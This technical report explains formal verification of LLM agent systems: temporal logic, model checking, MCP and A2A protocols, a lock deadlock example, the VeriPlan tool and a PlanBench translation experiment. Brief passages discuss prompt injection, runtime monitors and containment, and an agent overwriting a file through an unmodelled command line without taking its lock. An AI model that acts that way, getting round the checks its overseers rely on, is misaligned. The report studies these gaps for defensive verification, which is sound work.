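# Formal verification of LLM agent plans, coordination logic and protocols: what existing methods guarantee and leave unchecked

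## What a formal check of an agent system proves

Formal verification means describing a system mathematically and then showing, by proof or exhaustive computer search, that the description has a stated property. Designers of hardware and distributed databases have relied on it for decades. Researchers now apply it to systems built from LLM agents, which are programs where a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as tool calls or messages, and receives their results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) collects 38 studies, all published since 2022, on how to specify, verify or enforce safe behaviour in such agents.

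Agents are worth verifying because they take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending payments and deleting files, and because an LLM's choices differ from one run to the next. A thousand successful test runs cover at most a thousand orders of events, while verification aims to check every possible order.

*Soteria* (2026), a planning and enforcement system, defines an agent tightly enough to reason about. The definition has four parts: the LLM, a set of tools, the state of the outside environment, and a set of specifications, meaning rules for correct behaviour. What the agent does on one task is a trace:

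σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

Each entry in a trace records a tool call a, its arguments x and the result r. A specification is a logical formula that is true of some traces and false of others. *Soteria* tests usefulness separately, by checking only the final state of the environment, such as whether the reservation is gone and the customer got the right refund. An agent that does nothing breaks very few safety rules, so a proof of safety doesn't show that the agent completed its task.

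### Four things to check

The simplest thing to check is a plan, the sequence of actions an agent proposes to reach a goal. An agent asked to move a dental appointment might propose to look up the appointment, cancel it, search for a free slot and book one. A check could reveal that the plan cancels the appointment before finding out whether another slot is free. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to translate written plans into a form that a checking program accepts.

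A workflow graph is a diagram, written in code by a developer, of the steps an agent system may take and the moves allowed between them. For expense claims, the steps might be reading the receipt, assigning a category, getting a manager's approval and paying. A natural check is whether any path through the graph reaches payment without approval. In *GraphFlow* (2026), a workflow architecture of this kind, the graph fixes the order of steps, and the LLM decides what comes next only where the graph has a node for that decision. Outcomes are unpredictable only at marked nodes, where an AI model, a person or an external system supplies them.

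When several agents work at the same time, their coordination logic (the rules by which they exchange messages, wait for each other and share resources) also needs checking. For example, two agents writing one report need a rule about who may edit it when, and the agent that corrects the draft has to wait for a message that the draft is ready. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceFix* that coordination faults depend on rare timings, so agents following a set of rules can finish every observed run and still stall in the next.

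Agent protocols are published standards for messages between agents, tools and the programs that host them. For example, when a chat application requests Thursday's entries from a calendar service, a protocol specifies the format of the request and the reply. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) checks five such standards, alone and in combination.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an LLM application to tools and data. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. The host interacts with the user and selects tools, a server provides access to a data source or tool, and a client attached to the host manages the connection to one server. To run a search, the client sends a message that names the method (a tool call), the tool and its arguments, and the server returns the result.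 The version released on 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It has no opening handshake or session, and every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, which the LLM passes back as an argument. For verification, this means that some of the state moves from the protocol into values that the LLM has to copy correctly.

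The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly built by a different company. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and address. Another agent reads the card, sends a message and usually gets back a task with an identifier, then can follow the task's progress until it produces a result. The delegating agent does not see the other's tools, memory or plan. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August, the protocol moved to the foundation that already housed MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Deployments often use both protocols, because an agent that accepts a task over A2A may call its own tools over MCP.

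### States, transitions and properties

In this report, a "model" is a mathematical description of a system's states and moves, and "the LLM" is the neural network. One example of a system to model is an A2A task. Ghumare lists nine values for its state. A task can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the ninth value is a technical placeholder. A transition is an allowed move from one state to another, such as from submitted to working. Cancelling a completed task is not a transition, and an agent that tries it gets an error. A behaviour of the model is a path that begins in a starting state and follows transitions.

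TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, has the same parts. *AgentRFC* (2026), a framework for testing agent protocols, describes them as a formula Init that picks out the starting states, a formula Next that relates each state to its possible successors, and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

The two main kinds of property are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that no payment goes out without approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every submitted task ends. A finite stretch of behaviour that contains the bad event is enough to refute a safety property. Refuting a liveness property in a finite model takes a complete run in which the good event never happens, because the run either stops early or loops forever.

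Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both kinds of statement. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and three are used most. G p means that p holds from now on, F p means that p holds eventually (now or later), and p U q means that p holds until q does. For example, G (submitted → F ended) means that every submitted task eventually ends.

The until operator has a catch that matters for approval rules. The formula (¬pay) U approve, read as "no payment until approval", also demands that approval come at some point. If the manager never answers, the formula is false even though no money has moved. Someone who only wants to forbid unapproved payments has to write

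((¬pay) U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

which allows a run with neither approval nor payment. The shorter formula mixes a liveness demand into what looks like a safety rule. Nothing in a checking program can reveal which of the two the author had in mind.

Some rules need more than LTL's fixed list of true-or-false facts. In *Soteria*'s example, an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling that same reservation. The rule compares arguments across two calls, so *Soteria* states it in first-order logic, with variables for the calls and their contents. Plain LTL would need a separate formula for each reservation number. Because plans end, Dantas and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite sequences, where "eventually" means before the plan ends.

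Model checking automatically searches every state a model can reach for one that breaks a stated property. If the checker finds one, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads there. TLC, the usual checker for TLA+, needs finite limits, such as three agents or three messages in a queue. This is called a bounded check because it covers every reachable state within those limits but none beyond them, so a clean result for three agents does not rule out a fault that takes a fourth to trigger. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* claims only this for TLC, which it calls a "bounded counterexample generator".

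What a check proves also depends on how the tool handles runs that exceed its limits. Xia and colleagues allow at most three messages per channel by default, and TLC reports any overflow as an error instead of discarding the run. If TLC finds no errors, the check therefore also shows that no queue in the model exceeds its limit. The number of agents is fixed in the model.

### Two agents and two locks

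Suppose two agents both update a team's calendar and its budget sheet. Each file has a lock that only one agent can hold at a time, and an agent that asks for a lock in use has to wait. Agent A takes the calendar lock and then the sheet lock, while Agent B takes them in the opposite order. Once an agent holds both locks, it makes its changes, releases both locks in one step and starts again.

A pair of numbers is enough to describe the state, the first for how many locks A holds and the second for B. That gives nine pairs. Three of them, (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), would need two agents to hold the same lock, so the system can never reach them. The other six make up the whole model:

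| State | A holds | B holds | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | nothing | nothing | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | calendar | nothing | (2, 0), (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | nothing | sheet | (0, 2), (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | both | nothing | (0, 0) |
| (0, 2) | nothing | both | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | calendar | sheet | none |

The last row is a deadlock, a state in which no agent can proceed because each waits for something that will not come. The counterexample runs as follows:

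1. Neither agent holds a lock.
2. A takes the calendar lock.
3. B takes the sheet lock.
4. A asks for the sheet lock and waits, because B holds it.
5. B asks for the calendar lock and waits, because A holds it.

The system can reach the stuck state, (1, 1), in two moves. The rule that no two agents edit the same file at once holds in all six states, including this one, so a check of that rule alone would have passed. Tests could also easily miss the fault, because if A usually gets both locks before B wakes up, the system may run for months without reaching (1, 1).

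If both agents instead take the calendar lock first, the state (1, 1) is unreachable because both would have to hold that lock. Five reachable states remain. From (0, 0), either agent can take the calendar lock. The agent holding it can then take the sheet lock, and an agent holding both can release them. Every reachable state therefore has a successor, so the deadlock is gone.

The repair, which numbers the locks and lets agents take them only in rising order, works for any number of agents and locks. An agent then always waits for a lock with a higher number than any it already holds. If agents were stuck in a circle, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds, the numbers would have to rise all the way round and return to where they began, which is impossible. The argument covers only waiting for locks. If an agent can also wait for a message while it holds a lock, a circle can still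 form that includes the wait for the message.

The fixed order does not guarantee that both agents get a turn either. A can take both locks, release them and take them again forever while B waits. Because of this loop, the liveness property F (B holds both locks) fails unless we assume fairness, which here means that an agent that repeatedly gets the chance to move eventually does. Whether this assumption is true depends on the software that hands out the locks.

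### From the model to the running system

Everything so far concerns five or six rows of a table. Getting from there to a real system takes a short argument about sets, in which R is the running system, M is the model and φ is the property.

1. Every behaviour of R is a behaviour of M.
2. Every behaviour of M satisfies φ.
3. Therefore every behaviour of R satisfies φ.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) treats single runs the same way. A specification accepts a set of traces, and a run complies if its trace is in that set. The conclusion follows directly once both premises hold, but most of the difficulty is in establishing the first, conformance.

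"Behaviour" must mean a complete run, including how it ends. Suppose agent A takes the calendar lock and then its process crashes. The model allows every step up to the crash, but the run stops at (1, 0), and under the fairness assumption every run of M that reaches (1, 0) continues. The crashed run is therefore not a behaviour of M, so the first premise is false, and B may wait for ever even though the model has no deadlock.

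R may satisfy the property even if M breaks it, because the counterexample may be a path that the real software never takes. *AgentRFC* therefore replays each counterexample against a live implementation before counting it as a fault in that implementation.

A claim that a deployed system is safe therefore needs three links:

- the property expresses what people meant;
- the running system conforms to the model;
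- the model satisfies the property.

A model checker settles only whether the model satisfies the property.

A formal check doesn't establish whether the property expresses what people meant. In the lock example, the team wanted no lost updates, but the formal rule only prohibited two agents from editing a file at once. Agent A can read the sheet, release the lock, and later take it again to write back its old figures with one change. This erases anything B wrote in between without breaking the rule. Automatic translation makes such gaps more likely. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of LLM translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL is used more to describe tasks than to state safety rules, so this result is concerning but only indirect evidence of how well LLMs translate such rules.

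The strongest basis for conformance is a proof. *Containment Verification* gives one for PocketFlow, a small software framework for agents, using forward simulation. The proof shows that each starting state of the program corresponds to a starting state of the model, and that whenever the program can take a step, the model can take a matching one. By induction, every finite run of the program has a counterpart in the model. A more common basis is a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and blocks events that break a rule. How useful a monitor is depends on which rules it enforces. The one that Xia and colleagues built rejects messages on undeclared channels but does not enforce the order of steps, so agents can still reintroduce a deadlock that the checked version had removed.

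### The LLM as a free choice

Modellers usually represent an LLM's decision as a list of the actions it may take, and the checker explores all of them. They do this because nobody can write down an LLM's transitions as they could a lock's. PlusCal, the notation Xia and colleagues use for coordination logic, has an either/or construct for such choices. If a reviewing agent may approve a draft or ask for changes, the model checker TLC explores both answers, each with every possible order of the other agents' steps. The check ignores how likely the LLM is to give either answer.

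The result still holds if the prompt changes or a new version of the LLM is used, as long as the list of actions stays the same. It also holds under prompt injection, where an LLM treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, because the LLM can still choose only from that list. *Containment Verification* takes this idea furthest. It lets the AI produce any output in the typed action space, meaning any action the framework defines with arguments of the right type, and requires the surrounding software to keep its rules in every case.

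*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) instead checks the LLM's actual decisions. A program queries the LLM in every state it can reach, keeps only the transitions that follow from its answers, and passes the resulting model to a model checker. The result is exact, and an LLM can pass if it never makes the bad choice, even when that choice is available. But the result applies only to that LLM, with fixed random seeds and decisions that depend on the current state alone. For a deployed agent whose supplier updates the LLM every few months, it is usually better to model the LLM as free to make any available choice.

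This approach will still produce some counterexamples that depend on choices no actual LLM would make. It causes the most trouble for liveness properties. A reviewer who may always ask for changes may do so forever, which makes "the draft is eventually approved" false in the model. Xia and colleagues leave liveness unchecked for this reason.

The five-state model is accurate if software enforces the order in which agents take the two locks. If the order is only an instruction in each agent's prompt, an agent might not follow it, so an accurate model has to let each agent choose freely which lock to take first. A checker then finds the deadlock again, in which A takes the calendar, B takes the sheet, and each waits for the other.

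The method cannot cover an action missing from the model. Suppose the model allows an agent to take a lock, edit the budget sheet and release the lock, but the real agent also has a command line, which it can use to overwrite the sheet without taking the lock. The search never includes that action, so the checker will pass the model however long it runs. The guarantee in *Containment Verification* likewise covers only events that the model includes. A developer can close the gap by removing the command line or by making the software refuse every call that the model does not list.

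## VeriPlan: checking a plan against its user's rules

A plan is easy to model because it is a short list of steps. Finding out which rules it should obey is harder, since the person who knows them usually can't read or write logical formulas. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for such people. The user types a request in ordinary English and confirms the rules the software extracts from it. A model checker then tests the LLM's plan against those rules.

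In one example from the VeriPlan paper, a family counsellor, P1, must escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. The counsellor must not leave P2 alone with P3, or P3 alone with P4. This is the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, with P3 as the goat.

### The rule translator

When the user submits a request, GPT-4 drafts a plan. Separate GPT-4 prompts turn the same request into rules:

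1. One prompt picks out each rule and assigns it to a category of temporal constraint.
2. Another writes the rule as an LTL formula, following the template for that category.
3. A third rewrites the formula in the model checker's own language.
4. GPT-4 turns the result back into English for the user.

The user ticks the correct rules and can ask for a new version of the others. Only ticked rules go to the checker.

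There are six categories. The table gives an example of each, with some names shortened. In the "exclusive" row, w₂ means that P2 is in the waiting room, and likewise for the others.

| Category | Example rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time block | There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm | G (Wednesday ∧ 6pm) → F party |
| Sequential order | Don't cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed | G (¬cook U mix) |
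| Concurrent events | After dinner is cooked, the evening includes homework, walking the dog and cleaning up | G (F dinner ∧ F homework ∧ F dog ∧ F cleanup) |
| Conditional | When the alarm goes off, the coffee machine starts | G (alarm → F coffee) |
| Exclusive | P2 and P3 can't be alone together, nor can P3 and P4 | ¬((w₂ ∧ w₃) ∨ (w₃ ∧ w₄)) U (w₁ ∧ w₂ ∧ w₃ ∧ w₄) |
| Global | Everyone who starts at L1 must eventually arrive at L2 | G (all start at L1) → F (all arrive at L2) |

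Some of these formulas demand less than the sentence beside them. The "concurrent" formula drops the word "after", so a plan that cleans up before cooking can pass. The "exclusive" formula demands nothing at all in the counsellor's case. A formula p U q is true immediately if q is true at the start, and here q means that all four people are in the waiting room, which is where they begin. Every plan passes, including one that leaves P2 and P3 alone. For the waiting room, the rule about P2 and P3 should be

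G ((w₂ ∧ w₃) → w₁)

which means that whenever both are there, so is the counsellor. P3 and P4 need a similar formula, and the counselling room needs the same pair.

GPT-4 wrote a new formula for each rule in each session, so these printed examples don't prove that real users' rules had the same faults. They are still a concern because users confirm a rule by reading its English version. If the formula has lost a condition, an LLM that translates it back into English may restore the condition because the sentence sounds more natural with it. Because there are only six categories, ordinary code could produce the English from the formula, which would remove this risk.

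### The flexibility sliders

The user then sets a slider for each confirmed rule. At 100 percent, the rule is hard, and any plan that breaks it is invalid. Below 100 percent, the rule is soft, and VeriPlan notifies the user if a plan breaks it but still counts the plan as valid.

Each time it runs, VeriPlan checks the plan against only a sample of the soft rules, and rules with lower settings are less likely to be sampled. A clean report is therefore no evidence about whether the plan follows the soft rules left out, and the same plan can get a different report on the next run.

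In the paper's walk-through, the counsellor first sets every rule to 100 percent. After several failed plans, the counsellor lowers one rule to 50 percent, reasoning that it might be possible to travel with both P2 and P4. This concession was unnecessary, because the following plan obeys every rule:

1. Take P3 to the counselling room and return alone.
2. Take P2 across and bring P3 back.
3. Take P4 across and return alone.
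4. Take P3 across.

VeriPlan only checks finished plans, so repeated failures can't show whether the rules conflict or the LLM is planning badly. A model checker could determine which is true if it had the possible moves instead of a finished plan. It would try to prove that the family can never all arrive safely, and would return this route as a counterexample.

### The model checker

VeriPlan uses PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker, together with Stormpy, a Python interface to a similar checker called Storm. It first uses another GPT-4 prompt to translate the plan into PRISM's language. The checker examines each state of the plan and reports either that the plan is valid or which rules it breaks. VeriPlan asks users to confirm the translation of their rules, but not the translation of the plan.

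A fixed list of steps gives a model with a single path, so model checking's main strength, searching every possible order of events, adds little here. VeriPlan benefits mainly from having a model checker, rather than an LLM, apply the rules the same way each time.

If the plan breaks a rule, VeriPlan sends the list of broken rules to both the user and GPT-4, which writes a new plan. VeriPlan allows three attempts in total. If all three fail, it prompts the user to change the rules or their strictness.

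### A rule from sentence to verdict

Suppose a user writes "take the medicine only after breakfast". This is a rule about sequential order, so the template gives

G (¬medicine U breakfast)

To check a plan, we need to know which facts are true after each step. Assume that a fact stays true once a step has made it true, so that "breakfast" means the user has had breakfast at some point. Here are two plans:

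| Step | Plan A | True after this step | Plan B | True after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get up | neither | Get up | neither |
| 2 | Eat breakfast | breakfast | Take medicine | medicine |
| 3 | Take medicine | both | Eat breakfast | both |
| 4 | Go for a walk | both | Go for a walk | both |

LTL describes infinite sequences of states, but a plan is finite. The common solution, which Bauer and Haslum describe in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, is to repeat the plan's last state forever.

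Plan A passes. At step 1, breakfast is false, and medicine stays false until breakfast becomes true. From step 2 onwards, breakfast is true, which satisfies the until formula immediately. Plan B fails at step 1 because medicine is already true at step 2, before breakfast first becomes true at step 3. VeriPlan would report the broken rule and ask GPT-4 for another plan.

These verdicts depend on the assumption about facts. If "breakfast" were true only during the meal, plan A would fail at step 3, where medicine is true and breakfast no longer is. The G at the front causes this failure because it applies the requirement at every step. A pattern that TU Wien published for patrolling robots expresses the initial order of two locations as (¬l₂) U l₁, with no G in front. If the medicine rule were written that way, plan A would pass and plan B would fail under either assumption.

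In a plan for a whole week, if facts stay true once established, Monday's breakfast counts for every later day. A plan with medicine before breakfast on Tuesday therefore passes, although the user almost certainly meant the rule to apply every day. The formula also has no time limit, so breakfast at eight followed by medicine at midnight satisfies it.

### The user study

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan on 12 people aged 19 to 48, whom they found through university mailing lists. Five had little or no experience with LLMs. The tasks were the counsellor's puzzle, cooking several dishes for a dinner party, and scheduling a busy week. Each participant worked on two of the three and tried four versions of the system on each, in random order:

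- the full system;
- a version without the sliders;
- a version without the rule translator, so that participants could not correct the rules;
- the LLM alone.

After using each version, participants rated its usefulness, ease of use and output quality, along with their own satisfaction, on seven-point scales. The researchers compared the full system with each of the other versions.

| Measure | Without sliders | Without translator | LLM alone |
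|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of output | not significant | p = 0.0011 | p = 0.0013 |
| Usefulness | p = 0.047 | p = 0.009 | p = 0.0257 |
| Satisfaction | not significant | p = 0.007 | p = 0.0101 |
| Ease of use | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Every significant difference favours the full system, but the evidence is much firmer for the translator than for the sliders. The statistical test corrects for making three comparisons on each measure, but not for using four measures. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by four gives 0.0125, and the only significant result for the sliders does not meet this stricter threshold.

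Participants also had trouble with the sliders. Four did not understand what a given percentage would change, and one described the process as "a bit up in the air". Three disliked having to re-enter all their instructions to adjust a single rule. Ten wanted the checker to suggest a repair as well as list the broken rules.

A study of 12 people can reveal large differences in how they experience a system and is good for finding confusing features. It can't precisely estimate the benefit or show that the benefit extends to other groups and tasks. The bigger limitation is that the researchers asked how good the plans seemed but did not report how many were correct. They also didn't test a version with only the model checker removed, because the other two features depend on it.

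A later paper, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came closer to isolating the model checker's effect. It replaced the sliders with two labels, hard and soft. A model checker tests the hard rules and an LLM judges the soft ones. In a study with 12 participants, a version with only soft rules, and so no model checker, did not score significantly lower than the full system on any rating. Participants needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full system (p = 0.0176). The study is too small to show that the two versions are equally good, but ratings look like a poor way to measure what a model checker adds.

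### How much user confirmation can secure

VeriPlan's most useful idea is to have users check whether the software has understood their rules, which no model checker can determine. *Little Tricky Logic*, a set of surveys of students and researchers, found that people make most of their LTL errors when they translate English into formulas, so it is sensible that VeriPlan does the translation for them. VeriPlan's own study suggests that confirmation matters. Five participants gave up on the version without the translator after at most two attempts, because they could see that the rules were wrong but couldn't fix them. Five said that reading the extracted rules helped them organise a messy request and notice what was missing.

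However, people tend to approve what they are shown. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the right answer out of three 45 percent of the time. They did much better on valid specifications than on faulty ones, and presenting the formulas in English made no significant difference. The task was considerably harder than VeriPlan's, because participants had to think through every plan that a specification allowed, so the 45 percent figure does not apply to VeriPlan. The bias towards approval may well apply, particularly when approving a rule takes one tick.

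Siu and colleagues propose showing people example behaviours alongside a specification, which would suit VeriPlan. A user who saw that the medicine rule allows a Tuesday schedule with medicine before breakfast would spot the mistake far sooner than by rereading the original sentence.

Templates make confirmation easier because they limit the meanings a rule can have, but they also limit what users can ask for. One of VeriPlan's own examples calls for a three-hour writing block, but its formula leaves out the duration. U-Define drops the templates and lets an LLM translate freely, which introduces translation errors like those Ramani and colleagues studied in whole plans. It also still has the limits of LTL. Six professionals who tried U-Define wanted rules such as a budget of $3,500, at least one faculty speaker, and a month's wait for permits. These need arithmetic, counting or durations,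 and Lee and colleagues report that such rules led to more verification failures than in the study with general users.

The same professionals struggled to list all their rules because they followed many of them without thinking. Asking users to confirm the rules does little to help, since they can approve every rule on the screen and still have forgotten an important one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on robots that carry out people's requests, reports weaker performance when instructions leave preferences unstated.

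VeriPlan also has no independent description of what is possible. It builds its model from the text of the plan, so it treats an impossible step like any other unless a rule forbids it. It also stops checking once a plan passes. If P3 walks back to the waiting room alone while the counsellor is escorting P4, the plan still satisfies every rule, and VeriPlan cannot detect that the family is no longer following it.

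## Translating plans for a model checker: the PlanBench experiment

VeriPlan relies on GPT-4 to translate each plan correctly. In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan measured how well an LLM does this translation. Their LLM reads a task and a plan in prose, then writes a model and an LTL goal without rule templates or help from a user. The model checker NuSMV then checks whether the plan is valid.

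### From prose to a Kripke structure

The LLM writes the model as a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L), which has four parts:

- S is a finite set of states.
- S₀ is the set of states in which a run may begin.
- R is the set of allowed moves, each a pair of states.
- L lists the basic facts that are true in each state.

An LTL formula is true or false of a run because L fixes which facts hold at each point.

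The LLM builds this structure in four steps:

1. It turns each fact in the description, such as "the door is open", into a true-or-false variable.
2. It gives the variables their starting values.
3. It writes each action as a conditional update. The action's preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, guard the update, and its effects are the new values.
4. It adds a variable called "stage" that counts through the plan, so that the actions happen in order.

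The goal becomes F(goal), and NuSMV searches for a run in which the goal is never true. The plan counts as invalid if NuSMV finds such a run and as valid if there is none. If NuSMV cannot parse what the LLM wrote, the result is "unknown".

One way to run this search is bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples of up to k steps. It combines the starting values, k moves and the failure of the property into one formula of ordinary logic. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For a liveness property such as F(goal), the solver may miss the counterexample to a failing plan if k is smaller than the number of actions. Setting k to the number of actions is enough for a fixed plan whose last state repeats forever.

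### Results on PlanBench

PlanBench is a 2023 benchmark for testing LLMs on planning problems. In its plan-verification task, an LLM normally has to explain why a plan fails, but Ramani and colleagues asked only whether each plan was valid. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 one worked example each and had them translate the plans for the NuSMV model checker. They also asked each LLM to judge the plans directly.

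| Method | Unusable | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30 | 47.08 |
| GPT-5 directly | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65 | 15.27 |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o directly | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95 | 7.86 |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that were accepted, and F1 combines the two. The paper gives no unit for time, but GPT-5 took about a third as long when it judged plans directly, and it was more accurate.

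The gap is wider than the accuracy column suggests because Ramani and colleagues left the unusable outputs out of the scores. GPT-5 with NuSMV reached a verdict on 93.13 percent of plans and was right about 95.89 percent of those. If unusable outputs count as errors, its accuracy is

0.9313 × 95.89% ≈ 89.3%

The same calculation lowers GPT-4o's figure from 52.06 to about 34.0 percent. A fair comparison with direct judgement has to count every plan, because direct judgement produced a verdict on all of them. Leaving out the unusable outputs is still reasonable for measuring how far to trust the verdicts that were produced. An unusable output also does less harm than a wrong acceptance, since a user can try again.

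The published scores also imply that about 572 of every 1,000 plans decided by GPT-5 with NuSMV were valid. The method wrongly rejected about 38 of these and wrongly accepted about 3 invalid plans. Direct judgement made roughly 2 errors of each kind per 1,000. Using the checker therefore led to more valid plans being rejected, and it was no better than direct judgement at catching invalid ones.

With the model checker, GPT-4o was 52.06 percent accurate. About 56 percent of the plans it reached a verdict on were valid, so accepting every plan would have scored higher.

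### What the formal verdict adds

On this benchmark, asking GPT-5 directly is the better choice for someone who only wants a yes or no. NuSMV proves its verdict only for the formal model GPT-5 wrote, so the verdict can be wrong about the actual plan if GPT-5 misread the task or made a mistake in writing the model. Ramani and colleagues describe GPT-5's formal output as almost always syntactically perfect and able to act as a guarantee, but correct syntax ensures only that NuSMV can read the file.

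The main argument for using the checker is that a reviewer can inspect the NuSMV model. The reviewer can find the line where the model omits a fact, correct it and run the check again, and NuSMV will treat the rest exactly as before. The reviewer can also test new properties on the same model, or follow a counterexample to the step that went wrong. An LLM that judges a plan directly may explain its answer, but nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how it reached that answer.

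These advantages matter most when many plans share one environment. An expert could write and review a list of the available actions once, and the LLM would then only have to match each step of a new plan to an action on the list, a much smaller translation task than the one in the experiment. Ramani and colleagues did not test this arrangement or study whether NuSMV's counterexamples explained failures correctly, so the case for inspection is still theoretical.

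The 99.59 percent may also not carry over fully to new tasks. Dantas and colleagues warn that benchmark tasks may have appeared in LLMs' training data, and PlanBench was public well before GPT-5. Such exposure could inflate the results of direct judgement in particular, although nobody has shown that it did.

### How an invalid plan can reach its goal

The encoding has a gap that a correct translation would not close. Suppose an agent proposes to upgrade a database in three steps: stop the server, back up the database, then install the upgrade. The backup needs a disk that nobody has mounted. Following the four steps above, the backup becomes these two lines of the model:

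```
next(backed_up) := (stage = 1 & mounted) ? TRUE : backed_up;
next(stage)     := (stage < 3) ? stage + 1 : 3;
```

The first line makes "backed_up" true if the plan is at stage 1 and the disk is mounted, and otherwise leaves it alone. The second moves the plan to its next stage in either case. All the facts start out false, and the run goes like this:

| Stage | Action | Precondition | What happens |
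|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop the server | none | The server stops |
| 1 | Back up the database | disk mounted | Nothing, because the disk isn't mounted |
| 2 | Install the upgrade | server stopped | The upgrade succeeds |
| 3 | End of plan | none | Nothing |

The goal is an upgraded database. F(upgraded) is true because the upgrade has succeeded by stage 3, so NuSMV accepts the plan. A real agent would get an error at the backup, then either stop with the server down or upgrade a database that has no backup.

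By the usual definition the plan is invalid. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, state it in two parts: every action must be applicable in the state where it occurs, and the last state must satisfy the goal. The missing part can be added as a property that every precondition holds when its step begins:

G ((stage = 1 → mounted) ∧ (stage = 2 → stopped))

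This fails at stage 1, and the counterexample points straight at the backup.

F(goal) is also weaker than requiring the goal to hold in the last state, because it is true even if the plan reaches the goal and then undoes it. A plan with a fourth step that restored the old version would still pass. The stronger formula F(end ∧ goal), where "end" means that the stage variable has reached its final value, is false for that plan.

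Both gaps follow from the encoding as the paper describes it, and Ramani and colleagues report neither as a failure. They don't publish their prompt or the worked example, and either may have prevented the problem. For instance, if the model advances the stage only when the precondition holds, the upgrade plan gets stuck at stage 1 and F(upgraded) correctly fails. The results for GPT-5 suggest that the gaps had little effect, since it wrongly accepted only about 3 plans in 1,000. In many planning puzzles, a skipped step makes the later ones fail, so the goal is never reached. The gaps matter more in office tasks, where backups, approvals and notifications can often fail without stopping what comes next.

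### When checking is only simulation

A plan with a fixed order of actions, in a known environment, doesn't need a model checker. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the standard mathematics. A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts that it makes true, add(a), and facts that it makes false, del(a). Carrying out the action produces the state

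γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan validator starts from the initial state and applies the actions in order. Before applying each action a, it checks that the current state s contains every fact in pre(a), then replaces s with γ(s, a). After the last action, it checks that s contains every goal fact. This simulation determines whether the plan meets both parts of the definition of a valid plan. A program called VAL has done this for PDDL plans since 2004.

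As with VeriPlan's plans, the model has a single path. Checking that path amounts to simulating the plan, so a model checker provides no more information than VAL. PlanBench's problems are formally described in PDDL, so a validator could have used those files to label every plan without an LLM. The experiment therefore measures how well an LLM interprets prose and barely tests NuSMV's capabilities.

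Model checking is more useful when the run can branch. If nobody knows whether the backup disk is mounted, S₀ contains two states, and a property has to hold from both. Tool calls add branches, as do other agents and users who change their minds. Ten calls that can each succeed or time out give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs, and one simulation covers only one of them. A model checker merges runs that reach the same state. If only the number of failed calls so far matters later, the ten-call plan has just 66 states to search.

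A fixed plan of 300 actions has only 301 states, so exhaustive search is feasible. Getting an LLM to write 300 updates without a mistake is harder. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and they expect exhaustive search to become infeasible for tasks that need hundreds, which is right for models that branch.

### How often LLMs translate correctly

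Dantas and colleagues take their range of 24.8 to 34.2 percent for correct translations into PDDL from *Planetarium*. GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent with no examples or extra training, while Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight LLM from Google, scored 34.2 percent after Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned it on similar problems. Zuo and colleagues also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2.

PDDL divides a task into a domain file, which defines the possible actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. In *Planetarium*, the LLM receives the domain file and writes only the problem file. Zuo and colleagues compare this file with a correct version. They represent each problem as a graph of objects and facts, fill in any goal facts that the others imply, and look for a one-to-one match between the two graphs. Two files can therefore count as equivalent even if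 they use different names or spell out the goal in more or less detail.

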